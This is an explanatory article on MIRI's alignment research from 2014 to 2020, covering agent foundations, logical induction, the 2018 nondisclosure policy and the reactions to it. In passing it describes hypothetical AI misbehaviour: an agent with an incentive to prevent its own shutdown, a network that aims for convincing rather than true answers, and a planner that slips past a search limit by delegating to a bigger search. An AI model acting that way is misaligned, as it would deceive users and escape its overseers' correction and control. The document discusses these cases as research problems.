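# MIRI's failed research programme and its 2022 "Death With Dignity" post

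## What MIRI was and how it did research before 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. In 2017 its researchers began a new, engineering-heavy programme. Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep the results private by default, and in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) he conceded that the programme had "largely failed". In April 2022, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". A critic, replying in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, interpreted his first claim as being that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work.

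Yudkowsky had by then spent about two decades on the problem. In a later TED talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*), he said that he had more or less founded the field and that he thought he had failed. Soares was MIRI's executive director and a senior researcher in 2020. Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer and later chief executive, wrote the 2020 review (MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter*).

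MIRI's original purpose was nearly the opposite of its later one. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, according to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The organisation was then called the Singularity Institute. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reproduces its stated purpose on tax forms from 2000 to 2006, which was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Once Yudkowsky looked into how to make such a system friendly, he decided that the assumption about morality was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

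From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI's staff mostly built communities. These included groups for people worried about existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, and the rationality community, a loose network of people who want to reason better. Mathematical research became MIRI's main work only in 2013, about four years before the 2017 programme began.

### Two ways to work on alignment

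Much of the later argument about MIRI comes from a disagreement over method. Both sides ultimately worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Engineers usually train today's neural networks by gradient descent. They measure the network's error on some examples, shift its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The network gets better at the task, but nobody ever writes down what it is aiming at.

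Suppose a company trains a network to answer medical questions and scores each answer by how convincing doctors find it. The trained network might aim for true answers or for convincing ones, and the two aims would look much the same on the training questions. How could the company tell which aim the network has?

Prosaic alignment researchers assume that AGI will come from today's machine-learning methods, so they work with those methods. For example, they might test a network on questions whose true answers sound unconvincing, search its internal numbers for a difference between true and convincing answers, or change the scoring and train it again. Evan Hubinger, who did this kind of work at MIRI, compared eleven such proposals in 2020. He asked whether each one's training rewards the right thing, whether the resulting network has that goal, and whether the method can compete with less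 careful ones.

Theory-first researchers try to understand agency and optimisation in principle before they work on particular AI systems. They would say that the company's question is not yet clear enough to answer, because nobody can say exactly what it means for a mass of numbers to aim at something. Soares admitted that he had to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining "optimization" or "aiming". He also had reason to expect a wide gap between what a network is trained to do and what it aims at. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans like ice cream and use birth control. A network found by a similar blind search could end up with goals that only correlated with high scores during training.

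The two camps disagree about whether lessons from present networks will apply to far more capable ones, and about how much time there is. Soares granted that humanity does not need a coherent theory of optimisation to reach AGI, since evolution produced human intelligence without one, and he concluded that theorists must hurry. A prosaic researcher can accept the same premise but conclude that, if AGI is going to arrive without the theory, the useful research is whatever applies to the systems that get built.

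In 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, on advanced machine-learning systems. It presented the agenda's mix of approaches as a hedge in case some problems turned out to be unsolvable in practice. MIRI dropped the agenda when Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left, according to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*.

### The 2014 agenda

MIRI released its first agenda, with six supporting papers, in December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). It later renamed the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from its machine-learning agenda, and "agent foundations" became the usual name for MIRI's mathematical research on reasoning, decision and self-reference in idealised agents. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) posed three problems in the agenda: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it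 has, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make.

Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting with theory because testing has limits. They cited an experiment in which a search algorithm was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Instead, it turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. They inferred that good behaviour in tests, even extensive ones, is not enough for a system that can make plans its designers have not imagined. The designers also need to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and why they should expect it to succeed. The second has to wait for real systems, but Soares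 and Fallenstein thought researchers could start on the first at once.

Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible moves and replies and work backwards from the end. No computer can build the full tree, but a programmer who knows the ideal solution can see what a practical shortcut approximates, and so why it might work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of understanding of general intelligence. They acknowledged that engineers have often built things first and understood them later, and objected to this order only when a mistake could be catastrophic.

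The research problems were abstract but quite specific. One concerned the boundary between an agent and its world. In the standard mathematical model, developed by Ray Solomonoff, an agent is outside its environment, receives one bit of data at a time and predicts the next. A real AI system is a physical part of the world it reasons about, and Soares and Fallenstein asked what the equivalent theory would be for such an agent. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member who wrote about its ideas online, had discussed this problem in a 2013 blog post. Another, the shutdown problem, was to find a set of preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. A partial solution existed in 2014, but Soares and Fallenstein did not find it satisfactory.

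MIRI's researchers picked problems that few people were working on, that looked open to immediate progress, and that nobody could safely leave to later AI systems. They also wanted work that would help with alignment in particular, and they acknowledged the objection that decision theory and reasoning about mathematics sound like general AI theory. They replied that such results might well make intelligent systems easier to build, but would make aligned ones *markedly* easier to build. This was a prediction about how the theory would eventually be used, and nothing in the agenda could test it.

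### Deconfusion and the rocket

Soares later called the purpose of this research deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example is infinity. At ten, he puzzled over how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and over what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused.

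Georg Cantor resolved the puzzle in the nineteenth century by defining two collections as the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. Adding eight items to the front of an endless list moves every old item down eight places, but the new list still pairs off with the old one, so the size has not changed. Subtracting one infinite size from another has no single answer, so the step that led to 8 = 0 was never allowed. By the age of twenty, Soares could think clearly about all this despite being a far weaker mathematician than Cantor, because people can learn concepts that someone else has already developed.

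Soares thought AI researchers were still in a position like that of people in 1700. The chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo deal only with a board, so they pose no risk of taking over the world, however much computing power they have. Some alignment difficulties seem to start only when a system reasons about the real world. But Soares could not say why a hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is reasoning about the real world, while a chess program with a perfect model of the board is not.

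Outsiders have trouble judging this kind of work while it is under way. They could not assess MIRI's attempts to define agency with the hindsight that now makes it clear Cantor's definition was a good one. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, wrote that without the concept of deconfusion the institute's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

Yudkowsky made the case with a story, "The Rocket Alignment Problem". Its characters want to reach the Moon and can build rockets, but their world has no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Their theorists study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever. Nobody plans to travel by cannonball, but people who cannot solve this simpler problem do not understand what a rocket will do. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier essay version, uses the comparison to separate three jobs: getting safely off the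 Earth, choosing where to land, and working out how to get there, which takes more than pointing the rocket's nose at the Moon.

Real rocket engineers learned a great deal from failed launches, so the rocket analogy doesn't by itself support Yudkowsky's conclusion. He also needs the premise that a failure with smarter-than-human AI may leave no chance of a second attempt. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, another reply, grants that Newtonian mechanics would be useful to a Moon programme but points out that many of the other problems were at least as difficult.

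### Logical induction

MIRI's clearest research success was a 2016 paper. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces its subject with the example of the 10^100th digit of π. The digit has a definite value, but nobody knows it, so a sensible person would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory does not permit that answer. The theory requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic any statement implies a true one. A perfect reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory works well for uncertainty that you resolve by looking, such as the result of a coin toss you have not seen, but it cannot represent the uncertainty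 of someone who could settle a question by thinking for longer and has not had the time.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Scott Garrabrant, the MIRI researcher who developed the solution, was trying to meet two demands together. A good reasoner should respect logical relations between claims it cannot yet prove, and it should also notice statistical regularities such as the apparent randomness of π's digits. MIRI had simple algorithms for each and was surprised that they seemed incompatible.

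Garrabrant's answer was to treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a probability of 50% means anyone can buy or sell the share at 50 cents. If the reasoner prices "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" at 60 cents each, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe at most $1, because the program cannot output both. If the reasoner keeps pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as *n* grows, a trader who keeps selling collects 30 cents a share and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 20 cents a share. If the reasoner never corrects such mistakes, the trader's profits grow without limit.

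The logical induction criterion treats probabilities as prices and requires, very roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a finite amount can earn unlimited profits from them. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm meets this criterion, and that many other good properties follow from it. The algorithm can also handle sentences about itself. For the sentence "my probability for this sentence today is below 50%", its probability settles extremely close to 50% and moves above and below it in a way no efficient method can predict.

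No engineer could use the algorithm, because it is wildly inefficient, does not choose which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called it "ultimately impractical". Soares, announcing the result for MIRI, compared it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but which he credited with leading to practical techniques. He also hoped that it would help an AI system learn what people want. To avoid concluding that someone who makes a losing chess move wanted to lose, the system needs a model of a person who has not worked out every consequence of what they know. By 2018 he made a smaller claim, that the result gave "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" in mathematics.

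The paper got attention outside the institute. In *Stuff That's Happened*, a post on his computer-science blog, Aaronson called it major and said that it directly addressed a question his commenters kept raising. In the same year, twelve anonymous reviewers assessed three other recent MIRI papers for the Open Philanthropy Project, a possible funder (Soares 2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*).

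MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), in which Garrabrant took over the yearly forecasts from Soares, scores the institute's progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The area that includes reasoning about unproved mathematics scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Error tolerance, which covers the shutdown problem, scored 1 in both years, and value specification, the problem of giving a system the right goals, scored 1 and then 2. These are MIRI's own scores, and one large result counts for more than many small ones, but they still show the most progress in an area far from the questions of what an AI system should aim at and how people could correct it. In 2017 the leading area's score fell to 2.

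## The new research programme and the 2018 decision to keep results private

MIRI began the new programme in 2017 while continuing its agent foundations work. In a fundraising post that December, MIRI (2017) announced "a stronger push to experiment" and a plan to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. Its first engineering hires included Jesse Liptrap, who had worked on Google's Knowledge Graph for four years, and Nick Tarleton, a former lead architect at a search start-up. MIRI warned donors in a footnote that "experiment" means "most things tried don't work".

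In the same post, MIRI explained why it wanted a second line of research. Its staff had worked backwards from a good long-term future. People would need time to decide what kind of future they want, so somebody would first have to end the period in which a catastrophe could happen at any moment. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was to use a limited AGI system for a few concrete science and engineering tasks. The system's developers would have to be able to explain what each part was working on and why the parts were safe together, much as the builders of secure software can explain why it has no hidden weaknesses. MIRI did not expect developers to be able to make most kinds of AGI this understandable afterwards without years of delay, so it thought someone had to find an understandable way of building AI before anyone built AGI.

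### What MIRI wanted to build

Nate Soares, writing with other MIRI staff, announced the programme in November 2018. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on the 2014 agenda. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. MIRI planned to write software to test its researchers' intuitions, and tools for running many such tests quickly. Soares named three themes of the research but said the technical details would stay private for the time being.

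MIRI wanted new low-level foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent. Optimisation means searching for something that does well by some measure. Engineers can use gradient descent to train networks that label photographs, translate or play Go, because it requires little more than a way to measure error. But it keeps whatever numbers reduce the error, whether or not a person could understand them.

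Soares hoped for a method that would apply just as broadly, for some of the same reasons, but whose products people could understand and direct from the start. He did not need it to be fast or convenient, and he said it would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon. He also granted that many ways of attempting this are "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed".

Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong, the rationality community's main forum, in *On MIRI's new research directions*. A commenter there, Charlie Steiner, questioned this part of the plan. He argued that a model that recognises cats will be very complicated, and he doubted that choosing a different kind of model could prevent this. Perhaps researchers could organise the complexity better by building the model from reusable pieces, each about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. Soares had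 postponed the difficulty by not yet applying his method to cat recognition, but any replacement for gradient descent will eventually have to handle it.

Another theme was to find parts of cognition that can be "very transparent as cognition". Engineers can read every number in a neural network trained on medical questions and still not know what the network aims for. They could fairly easily understand a program made of hand-written rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". AI researchers built many such programs in earlier decades, using an approach now called GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI". These programs cope badly with situations their rules don't cover. Soares wanted pieces of thinking that a person could follow as thinking, without going back to GOFAI or cutting all ties to "subsymbolic" processing, in which no single number stands for a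 word or an idea. He did not say which pieces MIRI had in mind.

MIRI also planned experiments on alignment problems "deeper" than any that researchers had previously put into a computational environment. Soares gave no example under this heading, but he later said he hoped the work would help answer whether there is a loophole-free way to set an upper limit on how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser.

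Suppose a programmer tries to make a planning program cautious by limiting it to comparing a hundred plans. One of those plans might be "write a program that compares a billion plans, and do whatever it recommends". The planner can choose that plan without breaking its limit, so the limit doesn't make it cautious. With a small working model of the problem, researchers could propose a better way to count optimisation and test whether a search finds a way round it.

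Soares presented the new research as a different way to pursue deconfusion. He told readers who weren't excited by logical induction that they probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. He saw little use in improving existing systems' scores on measures of robustness, because he thought an AGI system built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

### Haskell, types and engineers

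MIRI wrote much of the new code in Haskell, a programming language with a strict type system. A function's type specifies the kinds of data it takes in and returns, and the compiler rejects any program whose types do not match. Type theory is the mathematical study of such systems.

You can learn a lot about some programs from their types, without running them or reading their code. Suppose a function takes a list of items of any type and returns one item of that type. Its code can't depend on what the items are and can't make a new one, so if it returns anything, it must return an item from the list. In richer type systems, a type can express a theorem, and any program of that type is a proof of it.

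This fits MIRI's goal of software whose behaviour people could establish by reasoning. Soares said all the new approaches used "high-level theoretical abstractions" to make it possible to reason coherently about the systems MIRI built. He also advertised the clear feedback engineers would get, such as "did my code type-check?" or "do we have a proof?" Theorists trying to define agency rarely get such quick answers. But researchers still had to judge for themselves whether a program captured anything important about optimisation, because it could pass every check without doing so.

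Soares thought the new work could grow faster than the old. Until then, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire what he called a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, whose taste in problems had to match MIRI's very closely. The new research seemed to him to "give out its own guideposts", meaning that one step suggested the next, so he could relax that requirement. He asked for people as capable as a very good Google programmer and did not require a PhD, a background in machine learning or any research experience. It helped to know Haskell and some type theory, although MIRI also hired people who knew no Haskell.

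MIRI hired more slowly than it increased its spending. In its next fundraiser, MIRI (2018) reported a net gain of two research staff towards its target of ten, and still called the target "doable (though ambitious)". It had also just hired Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer. It kept recruiting for agent foundations, but much more slowly. MIRI had spent $2.1 million in 2017 and expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018 and $4.8 million in 2019.

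Two staff members have added a little to Soares's account. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Shlegeris described his undisclosed work as thinking about "various kinds of math" and writing related programs. He said there were many questions he couldn't answer. Kmett, who has since left MIRI to run software at the chip company Groq, said he worked "around the edges", looking for obstacles to MIRI's goals in the surrounding research and trying to remove them. Like Soares, both describe a mixture of mathematics and programming, but neither identifies an algorithm, experiment or result. The fullest description of what MIRI was trying to do is still Soares's three themes, which he wrote to recruit engineers.

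In 2018 the researchers were confident. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and some hoped it might eventually lead to ways to attack the entire list of basic alignment problems. When Fallenstein began, they had not known whether her intuitions would lead anywhere. Since then, one line of inquiry had led to another, and they had found connections between strands that had seemed unrelated.

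While concentrating on the new research, Soares had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem from the 2014 agenda. The problem is how an agent can justify building a successor that reasons the same way it does. He promised a paper on the solution soon, "or, at least, eventually".

A solution to an old problem is real evidence of progress, and readers could have checked it once the paper came out. The rest is weaker evidence, because researchers would also keep finding exciting new questions if their basic approach were wrong. Soares acknowledged that, for the moment, outsiders would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations, and he guessed that most of them would see it as academic.

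### The policy and its reasons

The same announcement set out a policy that MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results its researchers discovered would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually base that decision on a specific safety benefit it expected from the release. This reversed the normal academic practice of publishing results unless there is a reason to withhold them.

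MIRI had practised some secrecy before. Salamon recalled that its staff "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. In 2017, MIRI listed "research closure" among the things a project would need to build AGI safely, along with strong security and trustworthy leaders. But in the same post it also said it aimed to share new insights with leading AI developers, most of whom it was on good terms with. The 2018 policy put that sharing off to an unspecified date.

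Soares gave five reasons for the decision. He said he was only trying to convey how he thought about it, and did not claim that his reasons would persuade every rational person in his position.

MIRI's first reason for keeping results private was that it wanted to reduce the risk of extinction quickly, and explaining its research to other people took time away from doing it. Soares also thought that most work motivated by AGI safety already went into some kind of outreach. He wanted MIRI to take "a straight shot" at the research problems and leave persuasion to others.

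Soares also thought half-formed ideas were of little use to anyone else. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares considered MIRI's current research, at best, like Faraday's notes. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI had written them, and he concluded that they weren't getting much from his explanations anyway.

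Maxwell, however, could write his equations because he had read Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes private, someone in his own laboratory would have had to do Maxwell's work. Under the new policy, MIRI would likewise need someone on its own staff to do this work, or would have to choose to show its notes to an outsider who could. Donald Hobson wrote in the LessWrong thread that the people who eventually solve the problem may not be researchers yet, and that a bright student who might join MIRI in five years would read even "rough scraps". Lack of time is a good reason not to write polished papers, but putting rough notes online takes very little time once someone has judged them safe.

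Soares also cited focus, though he did not count it as a major consideration on its own. He observed that people who did early work in a science were often isolated, which perhaps helped because they didn't have to keep translating their ideas into other people's language. Start-up founders had told similar stories about working in secret. Ben Pace agreed in the LessWrong thread and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of isolated work in the 1940s with giving him confidence in his own way of doing mathematics. These stories come from people who succeeded, so they don't show how many others worked alone and produced nothing.

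Of MIRI's reasons for keeping results private, the one with the most direct evidence was that privacy helped researchers think freely. They knew that an insight about alignment might, years later, help someone build more powerful AI. Many of them, including Soares, found themselves flinching from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. MIRI therefore tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nobody would share an idea outside without a slow process and the active support of everyone present. People reported that they thought more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. The new policy let MIRI check an idea's safety before sharing it publicly, rather than before colleagues discussed it.

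Soares pointed out that this benefit would be real even if the fears proved silly. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing in public how to prevent certain threats in case they give someone ideas. He agreed that separating what you think about from what you discuss has a real downside. But MIRI's evidence was its researchers' accounts of their own thinking, and Soares did not report whether working in private had led to better results. And if researchers mainly need privacy while they are first developing an idea, MIRI could give them that and still publish the idea a year later.

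### The danger of helping the wrong research

The remaining reason was the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do rather than how safely they do it. Soares compared two kinds of discovery.

One is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with small rounding errors, which can build up into a large error over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, a program works with a lower and an upper bound in place of a single number. For the square root of a number between 1.9 and 2.1, it gives bounds of 1.378 and 1.450, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up so that the true value cannot fall outside. Inventing this took careful thought about errors. It makes calculations slower, and its only advantage is a guarantee about the size of the error. Its discoverer can therefore tell everyone about it without any risk of speeding up the multiplications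 that neural networks depend on. Soares said that if MIRI's results were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, especially once they were easy to explain.

The other is probability theory. It was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms, even though it cannot recognise a cat on its own and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. If MIRI's work led to a theory this fundamental, the ideas that helped people aim an AI system might also help them build a stronger one. Soares found it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight he had, because the danger came from the other ideas it might lead to. He concluded that MIRI should release its results cautiously and perhaps only after very long delays.

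He conceded that this danger matters less if deep learning is already on the brink of AGI, because new theory would come too late to add much to capabilities. In that case, MIRI's research would be valuable mostly where people could apply it directly to deep-learning systems. Yet haste was the first reason on his list, and many people at MIRI thought it at least plausible that AGI would arrive soon. An earlier expected date for AGI strengthens the argument from haste but weakens the one from capabilities.

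The two can still support the same policy. Soares said that MIRI's staff were uncertain and disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and that he would not feel comfortable with a plan that was safe only if it came soon. Someone who does not know the date might expect to gain from keeping results private either way. If AGI is near, they save the time they would have spent on papers. If it is far off, they avoid giving a fundamental theory to people who would use it to build stronger systems.

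But the harm done by secrecy also depends on when AGI arrives. If it comes soon, its developers may never see MIRI's results if they are delayed for long, and people about to reach AGI by gradient descent have little use for an unfinished alternative. If AGI is decades away, MIRI has time to explain its work and train students into colleagues. The policy makes most sense for dates in between, when a small group has time to finish a theory and hand it over but outsiders could not learn enough to help. Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough confusion in time to pass the understanding on, but he gave no dates, so nobody could check whether his expectations fell within that range.

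He also had to explain how ideas could be nearly useless to outsiders and dangerous in their hands. He answered that later work building on an insight might make it dangerous five or ten years on. Alignment researchers could also build on it during those years, so to prefer secrecy you have to believe that the insight would help capabilities more than alignment. You might believe this because far more people work on capabilities, or because, as Soares complained, most people in the field "look at us kind of funny" when MIRI gets excited about logical induction. He did not try to estimate either effect.

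### What MIRI expected to lose

Soares listed five drawbacks and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would have more trouble attracting and assessing new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. Researchers elsewhere would miss insights that could have sped up their own work. MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and other scientists. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved their support. Keeping secrets also takes effort and can strain relations with other people.

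MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment. It ran four-and-a-half-day workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Shlegeris managed a scheme that paid people to study machine learning for three months. Soares wasn't very worried that keeping results private would slow down researchers outside MIRI, and he thought the other drawbacks would probably affect only MIRI.

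He said that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. It could accept them now because money was less scarce and outreach was no longer what it did best. On balance, he expected the research to go significantly faster.

Keeping results private made recruitment harder, which was awkward for this programme because MIRI had chosen it partly because ordinary good engineers could contribute, and it wanted to hire them quickly. Candidates now had to agree to live in Berkeley and work on something whose technical content MIRI had not published. They could meet the people and hear the general argument for worrying about AI at the workshops, but they had to judge the new approach to optimisation by three themes and the staff's reputation.

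A comment by John Maxwell in the LessWrong thread shows the kind of feedback MIRI stood to lose. Maxwell pointed out that MIRI used the word "optimization" in two ways. People in machine learning nearly always mean finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI sometimes meant that, and sometimes meant an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself by using one word for both. It mattered a great deal whether he was right, because MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation. Maxwell had only the announcement to go on, but a critic who could see the code might have been able to tell whether the researchers had mixed the two up in it.

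### How people responded in 2018 and 2019

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings, and called this the most extreme reaction to dangerous research that its reporters had seen. OpenAI had also written in its charter that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful, "if only so that it generates data" about what happens when a research group does this.

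Commenters in the LessWrong thread were mostly sympathetic, though those who hoped to work on the same problems saw a downside for themselves. A doctoral student writing as TurnTrout planned a dissertation on how to limit what an AI system does, and worried that he would spend it rediscovering things MIRI already knew. He understood the reasons for the policy and thought it might do good on balance. Pace called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about its own research progress. None of MIRI's staff answered in the thread, but Soares had admitted in the announcement that MIRI would collaborate less with outside researchers who cared about the same confusions. He called this "a real cost" and invited them to get in touch or consider joining.

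Maxwell did see an advantage in separate teams, arguing that groups working independently are less likely to overlook the same fatal flaw. He compared this to NASA having separate teams write the same software so that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. But someone eventually has to compare the versions, and independent alignment teams would likewise have to share their work with one another before anyone could choose the best approach or combine several.

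MIRI allowed exceptions. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger announced that he would join after an internship at OpenAI and that his research would stay public by default. He and MIRI had agreed that this was a reasonable exception for his agenda, which concerned whether a trained network has the goal its designers trained it for. He thought making AGI safe would take an entire field working together, so he needed to share his findings.

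A commenter on *What I'll be doing at MIRI* offered a mild reading of the policy, in which a project should be made public without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thinks it obviously should be. The aim was to spare researchers the pressure of deciding too early. This is looser than Soares's wording, under which MIRI would usually want a specific safety benefit before releasing anything. It also fits his argument about freedom of thought more closely than his argument about capabilities, because researchers who are sure their idea is harmless may be wrong about where it leads.

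Another commenter on the same post quoted advice they had recently given a friend: "Do not accept secrets lightly." They argued that people who know secrets cannot always give the true reasons for their beliefs and may decide that joining a public discussion is too much trouble. The commenter was glad that Hubinger would keep writing.

Donors had the most practical problem, because they had to judge MIRI's work without seeing most of it. One donor published a long annual review that compared AI safety organisations' published research with their budgets. MIRI published almost nothing in 2018. The reviewer accepted that some research might have to be secret and did not want to push anyone into revealing something dangerous to get a grant. But an outsider could not tell whether a group was silent for that reason or because it had failed to produce anything, because its members enjoyed believing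 that they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. The reviewer had given money to MIRI for many years and stopped that December, citing the lack of disclosure and MIRI's large budget and reserves.

The reviewer considered some ways around this problem. Large donors could read the private work and vouch for it to small ones, but the reviewer had not heard of MIRI having such an arrangement. Donors could also rely on the researchers' integrity, but the reviewer did not know the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, to have morals strict and predictable enough for that. MIRI's staff were generous with their time, though, in explaining what they could.

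The reviewer raised the same objection in 2019 and also worried about MIRI's isolation. Academic philosophers had criticised MIRI's work on decision theory that year. The reviewer thought the philosophers' main criticisms were wrong, but that they had shown convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they argued against. The reviewer suspected that secrecy was making this worse. MIRI asked the reviewer to mention that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein. According to MIRI's own report, the two had presented the paper at a workshop in 2017, before the policy began. Its acceptance shows that philosophers took MIRI's earlier public work seriously, but has no bearing on the private research.

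One reader of the 2019 review replied that MIRI had received little scrutiny when it was publishing openly. Most academics and companies had ignored its papers, and the few outsiders who engaged with them tended to say that they didn't see why the approach would work, but couldn't prove that it wouldn't. That is a fair description of the response to most of MIRI's output, but logical induction was an exception. The Open Philanthropy Project gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years largely because that paper impressed one reviewer. When MIRI kept results private, no outside expert could evaluate them and change a large funder's mind in this way.

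MIRI kept growing despite losing some small donors. It spent about $6 million in 2019 and planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020. Even the reader who defended MIRI wanted it to write up a few clear results over the next few years, such as the solution to the tiling agents problem. He had come to rely on its annual reports and few published results to judge how the research was going, and he dreaded learning after about five years of silence that the researchers had long ago decided it was doomed.

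## How the programme went and why it was stopped in 2020

By December 2019, MIRI had nearly met the target it set two years earlier of adding about ten research staff. MIRI (2019) reported that it had eight more than when it set the target. A ninth recruit was due in February 2020 and would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. The new staff included Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked on OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2, and Rafe Kennedy, who had a degree in physics and philosophy and had worked at a data science start-up. Kmett moved to Berkeley that year to work more closely with the team.

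MIRI planned to keep growing at the same rate and add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. It usually found recruits at its workshops for computer scientists, so it planned ten workshops for 2020, up from eight. Growth was costing more than it had forecast. MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019, up from the $4.4 million to $5.5 million it had expected in late 2018.

The hiring made sense only if adding people would speed up the research. MIRI had predicted in 2018 that it would, and a year later it was still optimistic that extra staff time would bring faster progress.

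### "Steady progress"

Soares told donors in 2019 that progress had been slower than he expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress" because he felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would get stuck on something they wanted to do, stare at the difficulty for hours, and then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly.

As an example, he described noticing that order theory was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Order theory is the mathematics of relations such as "is no larger than" and "is contained in". You can order any two numbers by size. You can also order some intervals by containment, since the interval from 2 to 3 is inside the interval from 1 to 4, but two partly overlapping intervals have no order because neither contains the other. A theorem about orderings in general applies to both cases, so researchers who see that three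 problems are all about orderings can replace three sets of ideas with one. Soares did not say what his three problems were, and he admitted that the description was extremely abstract.

He hoped that enough of this work would lead to exciting results on the central obstacles to alignment, and he expected them "reasonably soon". But he had expected results by then, so he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion and repairing his frameworks. He noted that research of this kind often goes years between sizeable results.

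Research that eventually succeeds can go years without results, but so can research that is going nowhere. Soares's main evidence that MIRI was on the right path was his feeling of becoming less confused, and a year later he no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as his main work. So the feeling was a poor guide to whether results would come soon. He may have understood more each week, but either learned things that did not help with alignment or learned too slowly.

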